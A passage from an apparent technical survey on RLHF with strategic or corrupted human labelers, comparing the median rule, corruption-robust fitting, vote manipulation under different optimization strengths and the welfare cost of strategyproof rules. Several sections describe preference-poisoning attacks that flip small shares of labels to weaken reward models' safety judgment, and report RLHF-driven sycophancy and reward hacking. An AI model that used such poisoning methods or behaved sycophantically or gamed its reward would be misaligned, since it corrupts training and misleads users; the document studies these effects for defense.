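A group making up 10% of labelers moves the median from the middle of the honest weights to their 56th percentile, however large its reports are. Only a group of half the labelers or more can push the median beyond what any honest labeler reported. The group can move the mean any distance unless the developer caps the weights. But with a cap that matches the honest range, the mean moves slightly less than the median, so the median's advantage comes entirely from limiting the effect of extreme reports.

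Neither statistic helps much when opinion is closely divided, because the policy depends on the sign of the median. If 52 labelers oppose a feature and 48 favor it, three opponents can reverse the result by changing sides.

### Counting false labels instead of asking why people lie

Another approach is to ignore motives. Researchers assume that some share of the labels is false, whether through malice, carelessness or collusion, and study how much worse the trained policy can get. Debmalya Mandal has worked on both approaches, as a co-author of the median rule and lead author of a paper on corrupted data.

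Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2024), in *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, let an attacker inspect the whole dataset and alter up to a share η of the comparisons in any way, including the features of the outputs. They assume that all the unaltered answers depend on the same true reward. Their algorithm searches for the reward model weights and the share 1 − η of comparisons that together make the kept answers most probable. It fits a reward model, drops the answers to which the model assigns the lowest probability, and repeats both steps until the fit stops improving. It then chooses a policy with a reinforcement learning method that also tolerates corrupted data. When the data cover some directions poorly, it adds a confidence set and pessimism, much as the median rule does.

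The guarantee depends on coverage. If the comparisons cover every direction well, the loss from corruption is nearly proportional to η, the share of false labels, when η is small. Under weaker conditions, the bound grows with √η or with the fourth root of η. Cutting η from 4% to 1% halves the √η bound but lowers the fourth-root bound by only 29%.

More data does not remove the loss if the share of false labels stays the same. A developer who sees A win 63% of its comparisons and knows that up to 10% of the labels may be false can conclude only that A's true share lies between 53% and 73%. By contrast, the median rule's bound on the gain from lying was supposed to shrink to zero as each labeler answered more questions. Mandal and colleagues also require the developer to supply η in advance. They tested their methods only in preliminary grid-world simulations and left fine-tuning language models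 to future work.

*Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (Bukharin, Hong and colleagues, 2024) keeps all the comparisons but allows each one its own error. Its method, R³M, adds an offset to the gap between the chosen and rejected outputs' rewards in the Bradley–Terry formula, so the model can fit an odd answer without changing the rewards. The method penalizes each offset by λ times its size, which keeps most offsets at zero. With λ = 0.5, for example, an answer receives an offset only if the rewards alone give it a probability below 50%, and the offset raises that probability to exactly 50%.

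The squared error in the fitted rewards is provably at most proportional to (s + m)/N, where s is the number of false labels, m the number of request–output combinations and N the total number of comparisons. With more data, this bound approaches zero only if the number of false labels grows more slowly than the dataset, which isn't the case when a group always supplies false labels for 5% of the comparisons.

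This theorem gives no reason to prefer R³M to ordinary fitting. It uses a penalty equivalent to λ = 1, so an offset of size x adds x to the penalty but raises the log-probability of the answer by less than x. The fit therefore sets every offset to zero. R³M then reduces to ordinary maximum likelihood with a cap on the rewards, so the bound applies equally to that method.

The case for the offsets therefore rests on experiments. Bukharin and colleagues trained three simulated robots on artificial preferences containing three kinds of error, which imitated noisy, short-sighted and irrational labelers. R³M beat standard training on every task. It also beat ordinary Direct Preference Optimization when used to train the language model Llama-2 7B for dialogue and summarization, with Claude 3 judging the outputs. None of these tests included labelers trying to steer the result.

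### Honest disagreement can look like corruption

Both methods treat improbable answers as suspect, but honest labelers give improbable answers too. Suppose A's true reward is 1 higher than B's, and honest labelers pick A in 73 of 100 comparisons. An attacker may then flip ten of the answers that favor A.

| Method | Fitted gap, no false labels | Fitted gap, ten flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary maximum likelihood | 0.99 | 0.53 |
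| Dropping the worst-fitting 10% | 1.46 | 0.85 |
| Offsets with λ = 0.5 | 1.48 | 0.88 |

Under attack, both methods get much closer to the true gap than ordinary fitting does. But when nobody lies, they discount honest answers for B and overstate the preference for A. Bukharin and colleagues take better performance on the original language-model data as a sign that those data contained some bad labels, but a method that strengthens the majority's preference in this way might score better even on clean data.

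When labelers want different things, dropping answers can remove an honest labeler's votes. After the vote trade, the three labelers have cast six votes, with two in favor of each feature and one against. Two of the six are false. If the developer correctly estimates that one third of the labels are false and drops the two votes that fit worst, they remove both of labeler 3's honest votes and keep both false ones. The guarantee of Mandal and colleagues does not cover this case, since the three labelers have three different rewards. Without a single true reward, the developer cannot tell a coordinated lie from a sincere majority using the answers alone.

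### How few false labels are enough

Later work has extended the theory without changing that assumption. Ni and Lai (2026), in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, study a system that collects one comparison at a time while an attacker flips up to C of them. Their algorithm gives less weight to comparisons in directions it has not yet estimated well, where one false answer would do the most damage. It sets each weight before seeing the answer, so the answer cannot affect it. The total loss from corruption grows in proportion to C, and the developer must know an upper limit on C. *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (2026) extends the problem to settings with several agents.

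For an attacker, the share of false labels matters more than their number. In *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) prove for a simplified form of Direct Preference Optimization that the number of flipped labels must grow at least in proportion to how strongly the clean data push training away from the attacker's target. They also cite a 2025 result by Nika and colleagues that an attacker who adds false comparisons must add a number proportional to the size of the dataset.

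In experiments, a small share of false labels can be enough to corrupt a model. *SAFER* (2025) reports tests that flipped between 0.5% and 5% of the labels in a preference dataset, chosen for their relevance to safety. The reward model became much worse at judging safety but remained nearly as good at judging ordinary chat. According to *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025), results from PoisonBench, a benchmark for such attacks, show a log-linear relation between the share of false preference data and the change in a model's behavior. If the change grows with the logarithm of the share, raising the share from 0.5% to 1% changes behavior as much as raising it from 5% to 10%.

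However, models do not always generalize from false labels. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026), where 10% of the preference pairs were false, models learned to prefer the planted response on nearly all of those pairs but only partly carried this preference over to new prompts. These experiments also let the attacker choose which labels in the whole dataset to falsify, which few labelers can do. An attacker with that choice can do more with 1% of the labels than a group that has to answer whatever pairs it receives.

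Attacks that succeed in experiments with a small share of false labels are consistent with the bounds, which limit the average loss over all requests. If 2% of requests concern safety and rewards run from 0 to 1, a system that fails on every one of them loses at most 0.02 on average. To account for such failures, Ni and Lai measure the average reward in the worst share α of outcomes, but this weakens the guarantee. When α is one tenth, the part of their bound due to false labels is ten times as large as for the ordinary average.

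### Giving accurate labelers more weight

A developer who can check labelers against something outside their own answers does not have to rely on the majority. Hao and Duan (2024), in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, propose a scheme of this kind that works over many rounds and needs no payments. In each round, every labeler states a probability that one output is better than another, and the system trains on the weighted average. It then observes which output customers actually prefer and multiplies each labeler's weight by

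1 − a × (her average squared error)

where a is a small step size. A labeler who believes that customers will prefer an output with probability 0.7 does best by saying so. Her expected squared error is 0.21 if she reports 0.7, 0.25 if she reports 0.5 and 0.30 if she reports 1.

Hao and Duan prove that labelers maximize their total weight over time by reporting honestly. They also show that the system's total error exceeds that of the best single labeler by an amount that grows with the square root of the number of rounds. Under a plain average or a median, this excess can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. They tested the scheme on real Reddit posts, but generated both the labelers' preferences and the customers' verdicts at random.

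Because the verdicts come from customers, even a majority of labelers who lie together would lose weight relative to an accurate minority. But the proof assumes that labelers want weight for its own sake. Kleine Buening and colleagues object that real labelers care about what the final policy does. With the five labelers and 100 rounds of one of Hao and Duan's simulations, the step size is about 0.12. A labeler who reports 1 instead of 0.7 in the first round moves the average by 0.06 and expects to lose only about 1% of her weight. In the last round, she loses nothing by exaggerating, because her future weight no longer matters.

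The same assumption explains why Hao and Duan find that the median is not truthful. In their model, each labeler wants the median to match her own report, so she does best by reporting her guess of where the others' reports will fall. A labeler who wants the median to be as close as possible to her ideal has no such reason to misreport.

Accuracy is also hard to define when customers disagree. Suppose 70% of customers prefer blunt answers and 30% prefer cautious ones. A labeler who always reports preferring blunt answers has an average squared error of 0.3, and one who always reports preferring cautious answers has an error of 0.7. After 100 rounds with the same step size, the first labeler has about 160 times as much weight as the second, although 30% of customers agree with the second. The second labeler could keep her weight by reporting 0.7 for blunt answers, but she would then be predicting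 other people's preferences instead of stating her own. Hao and Duan avoid this conflict by assuming that each labeler believes customers' preferences match hers.

### Whether lying still pays

Limiting the damage from false labels does not give labelers a reason to be honest. If each labeler can gain by lying, the share of false labels depends on how many labelers notice this. A bound on the damage that holds when 5% of labels are false is of little use once most people exaggerate. Kleine Buening and colleagues distinguish strategic labelers, who respond to incentives, from adversarial ones, whose presence the robust methods assume.

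Defenders of the corrupted-data approach can argue that incentives work only on people who have the preferences the theory assumes. A strategyproof rule does not deter someone who wants the system to fail, someone paid to give certain answers, or a group that trades votes. It also does not stop one person from opening ten accounts. Under a feature-by-feature majority, that person would answer honestly on all ten and be counted ten times.

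Using both kinds of protection together is difficult because a filter for false labels can itself reward lying. Suppose 100 labelers always pick the output they prefer, and they answer two queries with separate features. On the first query, 60 prefer A and 40 prefer B. On the second, all 100 prefer A. Pooled fitting gives B a 40% chance on the first query, and no labeler can gain by lying. If the developer drops the 10 worst-fitting answers out of 200, all ten are answers favoring B on the first query, so B's chance there falls to 30 out of 90, or 33.3%.

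One of the 40 can then help her side by falsely voting for B on the second query. Her vote is the only one for B against 99, so the filter drops it first and then removes only nine votes for B on the first query. B's chance there rises to 31 out of 91, or 34.1%. She loses nothing on the second query, because the filter removed her false vote.

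## Where the two analyses part: how the reward becomes behaviour

Kleine Buening and colleagues conclude that labelers can manipulate existing RLHF methods, while Wojtowicz and colleagues conclude that pooled training is strategyproof when labelers always pick the output they prefer. Wojtowicz and colleagues attribute the difference to noise, because a labeler can gain by answering more consistently only if their honest answers are partly random. But in the earlier election, all five labelers always picked the output they preferred, the developer pooled their answers, and two of them still gained by submitting a false ranking.

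In that case, the outcome depends on how the system uses the fitted scores. Kleine Buening and colleagues study an algorithm that returns the policy with the highest estimated reward. Wojtowicz and colleagues model a system that receives two outputs at a time and picks one at random, with the Bradley–Terry probabilities. The same false answers can help the person who gives them if the system always produces the top-scored output, but hurt that person if it picks randomly from each pair.

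### One false ranking, three deployments

In the election, three labelers favor A and two favor B. Everyone likes C least, but the two dissenters falsely rank A below it. With honest answers, C scores so low that the system practically never produces it. With the false rankings, the scores are about 1.24 for A, 1.55 for B and 0 for C. Suppose B is worth 1 to each dissenter, C is worth 0, and A is worth something in between.

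| How the system chooses | Shares of A, B, C, all honest | Shares of A, B, C after the lie | Dissenter's gain if A is worth 0.2 | Dissenter's gain if A is worth 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the top-scored output | 100%, 0%, 0% | 0%, 100%, 0% | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| At random among all three, β = 1 | 60%, 40%, 0% | 38%, 51%, 11% | 0.07 | −0.09 |
| At random between two, all pairs equally common | 53%, 47%, 0% | 40%, 47%, 13% | −0.03 | −0.12 |

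If the system always produces the top-scored output, the lie benefits the dissenters even if they only slightly prefer B to A. If it samples among all three outputs, starting from equal probabilities, the lie moves 22 percentage points of probability from A to B and C, split almost evenly. The dissenters then gain only if A is worth less than about 0.51 to them.

When the system chooses between pairs, the lie raises B's share against A from 40% to 58% but lowers its share against C from 100% to 82%, so B's total share does not change. The net effect is that C replaces A in 13% of cases, which leaves the dissenters worse off if A is worth anything to them.

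### Why the pairwise system punishes the lie

Wojtowicz and colleagues derive how a small change in the training data affects people. Giving slightly more weight to one answer moves the fitted weights in proportion to H⁻¹x. Here x is the difference between the two outputs' features, and

H = E[σ′(θ̂ · x_q) x_q x_qᵀ]

is an average over the training queries, with σ′ the slope of the Bradley–Terry curve. Multiplying this movement by a second matrix, J, gives the change in the system's impact. J has the same formula as H but averages over the queries the system meets in use.

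If the two sets of queries match, J equals H and the matrices cancel, so the impact changes in the direction x. The answer has the same total effect on people as if it had changed only the system's choice on that query. A labeler can therefore only lose by switching her answer away from the output she prefers.

The cancellation fails if the developer makes the system follow the scores more closely after fitting them. Suppose the system still chooses between pairs, but the developer doubles every score first. The false ranking then raises B's share from 44% to 53%, and the dissenters gain if A is worth less than 0.71 to them. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that such scaling helps people whose preferences agree with the model's and harms people whose preferences conflict with the model's. Their strategyproofness result applies only when the system uses the fitted scores without rescaling them.

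### When stronger optimization makes lying pay

The next table applies different penalties β to the system that samples among all three outputs. A smaller β means stronger optimization.

| β | B's share, all honest | B's share after the lie | The lie pays if A is worth less than | Dissenter's gain if A is worth 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 45% | 43% | It never pays | −0.18 |
| 1 | 40% | 51% | 0.51 | −0.09 |
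| 0.5 | 31% | 63% | 0.92 | 0.01 |
| 0.2 | 12% | 82% | 0.999 | 0.07 |
| Near 0 | 0% | 100% | 1 | 0.10 |

The dissenters lower A's score by promoting C. With β = 2, this hurts them badly because the system produces C 20% of the time. With β = 0.2, it produces C less than 0.1% of the time because C's score is far below the others. The small gap between A's and B's scores then almost entirely determines what the system produces.

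A formula from Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, describes the effect of optimization more generally. Let g be any property of an output, such as whether it agrees with a user's false belief. If β is the strength of the penalty (they use the letter for its inverse), training changes the average of g by

Cov(g, exp(r/β)) / Z

where the covariance is taken over the starting model's outputs and Z is the average of exp(r/β). A labeler's own payoff can take the place of g. When optimization is weak, the change is roughly the covariance of her payoff with the reward, divided by β, so the scores of all the common outputs matter to her. When it is strong, the exponential makes the highest scores dominate, and she can promote a bad output at little cost as long as it stays well below the top.

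Shapira and colleagues warn that stronger optimization does not always push behavior further in the same direction, because a few outputs with extremely high rewards can reverse the effect. Stronger optimization doesn't always increase the gain from lying either. If the system always produces the top-scored output, a lone liar among 500 labelers split in the same proportions gains nothing, because A still leads. With β = 1, her lie raises B's share from 40.0% to 40.1%, a tiny gain if she puts little value on A. Strong optimization therefore concentrates the incentive for lying in close contests, where a small change in the scores can reverse the order.

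### Choosing the best of several drafts

A developer can also use the reward model after training, by having the system generate N candidate outputs and return the one with the highest score. Shapira and colleagues treat this method, called best-of-N, as a second way to control optimization strength. Best-of-N depends only on the order of the scores, which makes it especially easy for the dissenters to exploit.

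Suppose the starting model produces A, B and C equally often, and the system draws two candidates independently. It returns the top-scored output 56% of the time, the next one 33% and the last one 11%. The false ranking swaps the shares of A and B but leaves C at 11%, so the dissenters gain whenever they prefer B to A. If B is worth 1 to them and A is worth 0.9, they gain 0.02 with two candidates and 0.06 with four. The gain approaches 0.10 as the number of candidates grows.

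The result reverses if the system draws the same two candidates but chooses between them at random, with the Bradley–Terry probabilities. The false ranking then leaves each dissenter worse off by 0.08. A developer who wanted the guarantee of Wojtowicz and colleagues for a language model could build such a system, provided labelers had compared pairs drawn the same way. But it would make less use of the reward model. With honest labels, it would produce A 47% of the time, compared with 56% for ordinary best-of-two.

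### Random choice does not protect every method

The false ranking works in one pooled system and fails in another because the two systems use their scores differently. The papers also differ in the methods they study. Kleine Buening and colleagues build their counterexamples for methods that fit a separate reward to each labeler, and the theorem about pooled training does not cover those methods.

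The MaxMin-RLHF example leaves out the penalty, but restoring it does not remove the incentive to lie. Without the penalty, the liar gains 1/7, or about 0.14, if the policy can mix the two outputs. With the penalty, β = 1 and equal starting probabilities, lying raises the probability of B from 47% to 57%, and her gain falls to about 0.03. In the five-labeler election, however, when A is worth 0.9, a lie that helps the liar without the penalty hurts her with it, so leaving the penalty out can change the conclusion.

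### How strongly developers optimize

*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) describes reward maximization with a penalty as the typical objective in RLHF and traces it to practical implementations. Direct Preference Optimization is designed to produce the same kind of policy, and its β plays the same role as the penalty's weight. In both methods, the intended policy gives some probability to every output the starting model could produce, rather than always choosing the top-scored one.

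To place a real system in the table above, one would need to know β, how far apart the reward model scores typical outputs, and whether the developer applies best-of-N afterward. The gap between scores matters because the policy depends on the rewards divided by β, so a reward gap of 0.1 with β = 0.1 has the same effect as a gap of 1 with β = 1.

Some evidence suggests that optimization is strong enough to change behavior noticeably. Shapira and colleagues report that language models often become more sycophantic after training on human preferences, meaning they agree more with users who are wrong. They also cite OpenAI, which blamed a decline in a model's behavior on giving too much weight to short-term preference signals. In their own experiments, rewards often favored agreement, which caused behavior to drift in every configuration they considered. However, these findings do not establish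 how small β is in practice, because a system that only reproduced the labelers' average choices could also become more sycophantic if labelers liked agreement.

Developers also have a reason to stop short of maximizing the reward. When a system pursues a flawed reward model too hard, its score keeps rising while its real quality falls, a problem known as reward hacking. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf et al., 2025) introduces HedgeTune, an algorithm that finds the best setting for optimization applied while the language model is in use. The paper reports that this restraint reduces reward hacking and gives a better balance between reward and distortion on math, reasoning and human-preference tasks. A system tuned this way would fall somewhere between ignoring the reward model and always following it.

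The analysis by Kleine Buening and colleagues is closer to practice for language models, though it assumes the system follows its scores more closely than it does. A chatbot composes its answer from an enormous range of possible outputs rather than choosing between two it is given. Procaccia, who also worked on the paper by Wojtowicz and colleagues, uses this broader kind of policy in the sycophancy paper. Even with few candidates, best-of-N moves a system closer to always choosing the top-scoring answer.

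The pairwise model more naturally fits systems that choose between given options. Three of the four datasets that Wojtowicz and colleagues analyze concern such choices: kidney allocation, charitable food distribution and trolley problems, in which people decide whom to save in an unavoidable accident. But the guarantee also requires the choice to be random, so it would not hold for a program that always gave the kidney to the higher-scored patient.

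### An experiment on real models

Wojtowicz and colleagues calculate the effects of their rules directly from people's fitted preferences, without training a language model. They therefore do not test whether a false ranking would help a labeler once a language model has learned from it.

Researchers could test this with the 2,387 preference vectors that Wojtowicz and colleagues fitted to annotators of language-model responses. They would treat the vectors as the annotators' true preferences and generate one set of honest labels from them. In other sets, a few annotators would submit false rankings designed to help outputs they like. The researchers would train the same language model on each set with several values of β, and apply best-of-N with several values of N. They would then use the liars' true preferences to score the models' answers to new requests.

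The experiment should also include annotators who report their true preferences but answer more consistently than they honestly would. Otherwise, a gain from exaggeration could look like a gain from false rankings. Repeated training runs on honest labels would show how much the scores vary by chance, which matters because one annotator among thousands has little influence. The effect of a larger group of liars would be easier to detect, but their gains could come from trading votes, so the experiment would need to vary group size.

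If people who submitted false rankings lost reward at every optimisation strength that developers plausibly use, the reassuring result for pooled training would extend well beyond pairwise choices. If they began to gain reward as β fell or N rose, a developer could not judge the incentive to lie from the reward model alone and would have to test each deployment setting separately. The theory predicts that any gains would be largest on requests where the two best outputs have nearly equal scores.

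## How much welfare strategyproof rules give up

Labelers can easily exaggerate how strongly they feel, so rules that stop them from gaining by it mostly ignore strength of preference. The median rule counts how many labelers like a feature, and voting by query counts how many prefer an output. Random dictatorship follows one randomly chosen labeler's preferences, however strong they are. All three can therefore give up welfare when a large group with weak preferences opposes a smaller group with strong ones.

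Suppose 60% of labelers give a feature a weight of −0.1, the other 40% give it a weight of 1, and the policy can set its level anywhere from −1 to 1. The average weight is 0.6 × (−0.1) + 0.4 × 1, or 0.34, so raising the feature to 1 yields average welfare of 0.34. The median weight is −0.1, so the median rule lowers the feature to −1 and yields −0.34, which is worse than the welfare of 0 from ignoring the feedback and leaving the feature at 0.

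The loss here is 0.68. If all weights lie between −1 and 1, the loss on one feature can approach 1 but never exceed it. When the median weight is negative, at least half the labelers have negative weights, so the average weight is below 0.5. The loss from choosing the wrong end of the range is twice that average.

### When everyone exaggerates

The figure of 0.68 comes from comparing the median rule with a developer who averages honest weights. But under averaging, each labeler does best by reporting the largest weight allowed in the direction she prefers. With a cap of 1 on the size of each weight, 60% of labelers report −1 and 40% report 1. The average becomes −0.2, and the developer lowers the feature, as the median rule would.

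The next table extends the example to pooled fitting. Labelers compare an output at level 1 with one at level −1, and the finished system chooses between the same two. When everyone is honest, the larger group picks the level 1 output 45% of the time and the smaller group picks it 88% of the time, so labelers pick it in 62% of comparisons overall. When everyone exaggerates as much as possible, they pick it in 40%.

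| Rule | Welfare, all honest | Welfare, all exaggerate |
|---|---|---|
| Average of separately fitted weights, capped at 1 | 0.34 | −0.34 |
| Pooled fitting, always the top-scored output | 0.34 | −0.34 |
| Pooled fitting, random choice between the two | 0.08 | −0.07 |
| Random dictatorship | −0.07 | −0.07 |
| Median rule | −0.34 | −0.34 |

How strongly people feel can be inferred from honest but noisy answers, but this information is lost when they exaggerate. Averaging then gives the same result as the median rule, and pooled fitting with random choice gives the same result as random dictatorship. In this example, a strategyproof rule gives up welfare only if enough labelers would have been honest without it. Averaging would still raise the feature unless more than about 63% of the larger group exaggerated, since the smaller group already reports the maximum.

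### The welfare bound for the median rule

Kleine Buening and colleagues give a much more favorable account of the median rule in Theorem 4.2 of their preprint. If all labelers answer honestly, then with probability at least 1 − δ the policy's suboptimality is at most

c · √(d log(k/δ)/k) + c · k · κ* · √((d + log(k/δ))/n)

Here c stands for constants, and κ* is the largest of the labelers' coverage coefficients. These coefficients are computed only for the best policy π*, not for every policy the system might adopt.

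The part of the bound without n accounts for disagreement among labelers, which can make the median of their true weights differ from the average. The part with n accounts for errors in estimating those weights. Both parts shrink to zero if the number of labelers grows and the number of comparisons per labeler grows fast enough, so the preprint concludes that the algorithm converges to the optimal policy.

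The disagreement term comes from Lemma A.2, which assumes that labelers' weights are drawn independently from one sub-Gaussian distribution (one without heavy tails). Under the lemma, the median and the average differ by at most a multiple of √(d/k), apart from a factor for the chance of error. The 60/40 population satisfies these assumptions because its weights are bounded, but its median and average stay 0.44 apart however many labelers join. The median is −0.1 about 75% of the time with 11 labelers drawn at random from this population and about 98% of the time with 101, so recruiting more people makes the bad policy more likely. According to a corollary in the preprint, the approximation ratio approaches 1 as labelers join, provided there are enough data, but for this population it approaches −1.

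According to the proof, the median can lie far below the average only if at least half the labelers do, which is unlikely because each labeler has only a small chance of being that far below. That chance is small for distances well beyond the usual spread of weights, but for shorter distances it can exceed one half. In the example, 60% of labelers are 0.44 below the average.

Repairing the lemma requires assuming that the distribution of weights is symmetric and that enough labelers are near the middle. Symmetry alone is not enough. Suppose labelers are equally likely to have a weight of −0.5 or 1.5, which gives an average of 0.5. With any odd number of labelers, the median is −0.5 half the time. The policy then lowers the feature and yields welfare of about −0.5 when about 0.5 was possible. If the weights instead follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the median and average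 of 100 labelers typically differ by only about 0.08.

A weaker bound holds for every population. Suppose the developer knows all the weights, and levels run from −1 to 1. The median rule then loses nothing on a feature whose median and average weights have the same sign. If the signs differ, it loses twice the size of the average, which is at most twice the distance between the average and the median. That distance never exceeds one standard deviation, so the loss on each feature is at most two standard deviations. The loss is small when labelers nearly agree, but adding more labelers from the same population does not remove it.

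### Whether more labelers make estimation worse

The estimation term in Theorem 4.2 grows in proportion to k, the number of labelers. Ignoring constants, logarithms and coverage, it stays below the disagreement term only if k√(d/n) is at most √(d/k), which means that n, the number of comparisons per labeler, must be at least k³. Ten labelers would need to supply 1,000 comparisons each, and 100 labelers would need to supply a million each. The 2,387 annotators in the language-model data that Wojtowicz and colleagues analyzed would each need to supply about 14 billion, but they supplied about 57 each on average. At 57 comparisons per person, the bound is smallest with only two or three labelers.

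The factor k appears because the proof replaces the labelers' true weights with other plausible weights one person at a time and adds up the largest shift each replacement could cause. But these shifts cannot accumulate in the median. If no labeler's weight on a feature is off by more than 0.1, the median is off by at most 0.1, however many labelers there are. Without the factor k, the estimation term would fall below the disagreement term once n was roughly as large as k, so 100 labelers would need about 100 comparisons each instead of a million.

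This argument needs good data about every feature separately. The preprint's proof assumes that data about the best policy alone is enough, and it mishandles linked uncertainties in the same way as the proof of approximate strategyproofness. In the earlier example, the second labeler's two weights add up to 0.2, but the split between them is unknown. Every labeler's reward from setting both features to 1 is then known exactly, so by the proof's reasoning that policy's score should have no error. But its score under the possible medians ranges from −0.3 to 0.2.

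Kleine Buening and colleagues say that the median suffers from the factor k even when all labelers have identical rewards, but this is not true when each feature has its own well-estimated interval. They also state that no algorithm can reduce the worst-case loss below a multiple of √(d/n), so some loss from limited data is unavoidable. That loss need not grow in proportion to the number of labelers.

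### Why a lottery can miss the best compromise

Random dictatorship can lose almost all the available welfare even when the developer knows everyone's weights. For any fixed lottery and any fraction δ, some set of preferences leaves the lottery with at most δ of the best possible welfare (Wojtowicz and colleagues, Proposition 3). The result requires that welfare depend on more than one person and that impacts vary in at least two dimensions. As before, zero welfare is the welfare from deciding every query by coin toss.

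Suppose two queries are equally common. On the first, A has 1 more unit of feature 1 than B, and on the second, A has 1 more unit of feature 2.

| | Gain from A over B, query 1 | Gain from A over B, query 2 | Preferred outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labeler 1 | 1.4 | 0.6 | A, A |
| Labeler 2 | −0.1 | −0.9 | B, B |
| Labeler 3 | −0.1 | −0.9 | B, B |
| Average | 0.4 | −0.4 | A, B |

Choosing A on the first query and B on the second yields average welfare of 0.2, but no labeler wants that combination. Each labeler wants the same output on both queries, so a lottery that picks one labeler as dictator chooses A with the same probability on both. Any gain on one query therefore cancels the loss on the other, and welfare is 0 whatever each labeler's chance of selection. A majority vote on each query chooses B both times and also yields 0.

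The proof of Proposition 3 generalizes this construction. One person's preferences along some direction cancel everyone else's opposing preferences, so the average points in a direction nobody would choose alone. In the proof, that average also shrinks toward zero, so little welfare is available and the lottery loses nearly all of it. The example shows that the loss can also be substantial in absolute terms.

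Proposition 6 bounds the loss by how much labelers' preferences differ. Write θ̄ for the average weight vector and D for the greatest distance between two possible impacts. If labeler i has probability λᵢ of being drawn, the lottery loses at most

D · (λ₁‖θ₁ − θ̄‖ + … + λₖ‖θₖ − θ̄‖)

A dictator does at least as well under her favorite policy as under the policy that is best on average. So her favorite policy can be worse for the average labeler only to the extent that her weights differ from the average weights.

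In the three-person example with equal chances, the bound is about 0.67. The actual loss is 0.2, and even the worst policy would lose only 0.4, so the bound is uninformative here. The bound also treats differences in decisiveness as disagreement. If everyone wants the same outputs but one labeler's weight vector is ten times as long as the others', the bound is positive even though the lottery loses nothing. The bound is informative only when people's weight vectors are close in both direction and length.

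### Losses on real preferences

To see how large the loss is in practice, Wojtowicz and colleagues calculated it for four sets of real choices:

- **Kidney allocation:** Respondents chose which of two patients should receive a kidney, based on five features such as years of waiting and life-years gained. Each answered about 400 comparisons.
- **Food distribution:** Nineteen stakeholders in 412 Food Rescue, a charitable food program, each made 45 choices between possible recipients, based on seven features such as poverty and distance.
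- **Moral Machine:** People chose which of two groups to save in trolley problems, with features for 20 types of character. The analysis kept people with 100 to 500 responses and screened out bots.
- **Community Alignment:** The 2,387 annotators compared language-model responses, with at least 20 answers each.

They treated the weights fitted to each person's choices as that person's true preferences, and assumed that the finished system would receive the same queries as the participants. They compared a lottery giving everyone an equal chance with the best policy for the average weights.

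| Dataset | Held-out choices the fitted models predict | Average majority margin | Welfare lost by the lottery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney allocation | 87.8% | 0.66 | 15.7% |
| Community Alignment | 74.5% | 0.60 | 26.0% |
| Food distribution | 79.5% | 0.52 | 31.0% |
| Moral Machine | 60.1% | 0.41 | 41.8% |

The majority margin is the gap between the shares of people favoring each option, averaged over queries. A margin of 0.66 corresponds to an 83–17 split, and 0.41 to roughly 70–30. The loss is a fraction of the best policy's improvement over a coin toss, so the lottery keeps 74% of that improvement on Community Alignment.

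The lottery loses less welfare when the majority's margin is larger. On a query with an 80–20 split, it follows the majority 80% of the time and the minority 20%. If the majority's choice is also best on average, the lottery keeps 60% of the welfare at stake on that query, which equals the margin. Across all queries, the share it keeps is the average margin, weighted by the welfare at stake on each query and counted as negative where the majority's choice is not the best on average. In all four datasets, this share is 14 to 18 percentage points higher than the unweighted average margin, so majorities tend to be larger, or more often right, where more welfare is at stake.

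The lottery can therefore lose a lot even when everyone cares equally. If 80% prefer A by 1 and 20% prefer B by 1, it loses 40% of the available welfare, while a majority vote loses nothing. Majority voting on each query is also strategyproof, but Wojtowicz and colleagues do not report how it would do on their data. Its loss can still be bounded using the lottery's. On each query where the majority is wrong, the lottery loses at least all the available welfare, and majority voting loses exactly twice the available welfare. Majority voting therefore loses at most twice as much as the lottery overall, which puts its loss on the kidney data between 0% and 31.4%.

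Wojtowicz and colleagues attribute the limited losses to the absence of the extreme conflicts in Proposition 3. They note that people in the kidney and food data mostly agree on whether each feature is good or bad but differ in how much it matters, while people in the other two datasets often disagree on both. But the lottery loses more welfare on the food data than on Community Alignment, so agreement about individual features does not guarantee a smaller loss. Two people who both want food to go to poorer and closer recipients can still disagree when choosing between a poorer recipient and a closer one.

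Estimation errors probably inflate these losses, because wrongly fitted preferences make people look more divided than they are. Suppose 80% truly prefer A, everyone cares equally, and each fitted preference has a 15% chance of pointing the wrong way. The apparent split is then 71–29, and the lottery's apparent loss rises from 40% to 58%. The concern is greatest for Moral Machine. In a test on 200 of its annotators, the fitted models had an average log loss of 1.005 on choices left out of the fitting, which is worse than the 0.693 from always predicting a 50% chance. The 41.8% loss may therefore reflect poor estimates as much as real disagreement.

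The lottery produces less total welfare but distributes it more evenly. When choices are highly consistent, welfare varies less across people under the lottery than under pooled training or the policy that maximizes average welfare. Someone in a 20% minority gets her way a fifth of the time instead of never. On Community Alignment, all three methods still leave some annotators worse off than a coin toss would.

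Wojtowicz and colleagues treated the recorded answers as honest and simulated no false ones, so the losses measure how much welfare is lost by using a strategyproof rule when everyone answers honestly. If people exaggerated to influence the policy, the best policy for the average weights could not be achieved. The percentages apply only to random dictatorship, and neither paper calculates how much the median rule would lose on real preferences.

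### What pooled training loses when everyone is honest

Rejecting a strategyproof rule does not guarantee the best possible policy. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) studied how much welfare standard methods lose when people with different preferences answer honestly. They measured this loss by distortion, the worst-case ratio of the best possible welfare to the welfare a method achieves. A distortion of 4 means a method may deliver as little as a quarter of the best possible welfare.

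Each person's utilities lie between 0 and 1. The Bradley–Terry formula multiplies the utility gap between two outputs by a number t, and the larger t is, the more consistently people choose the output they value more. With t = 5, someone who values one output at 1 and another at 0 picks the first more than 99% of the time.

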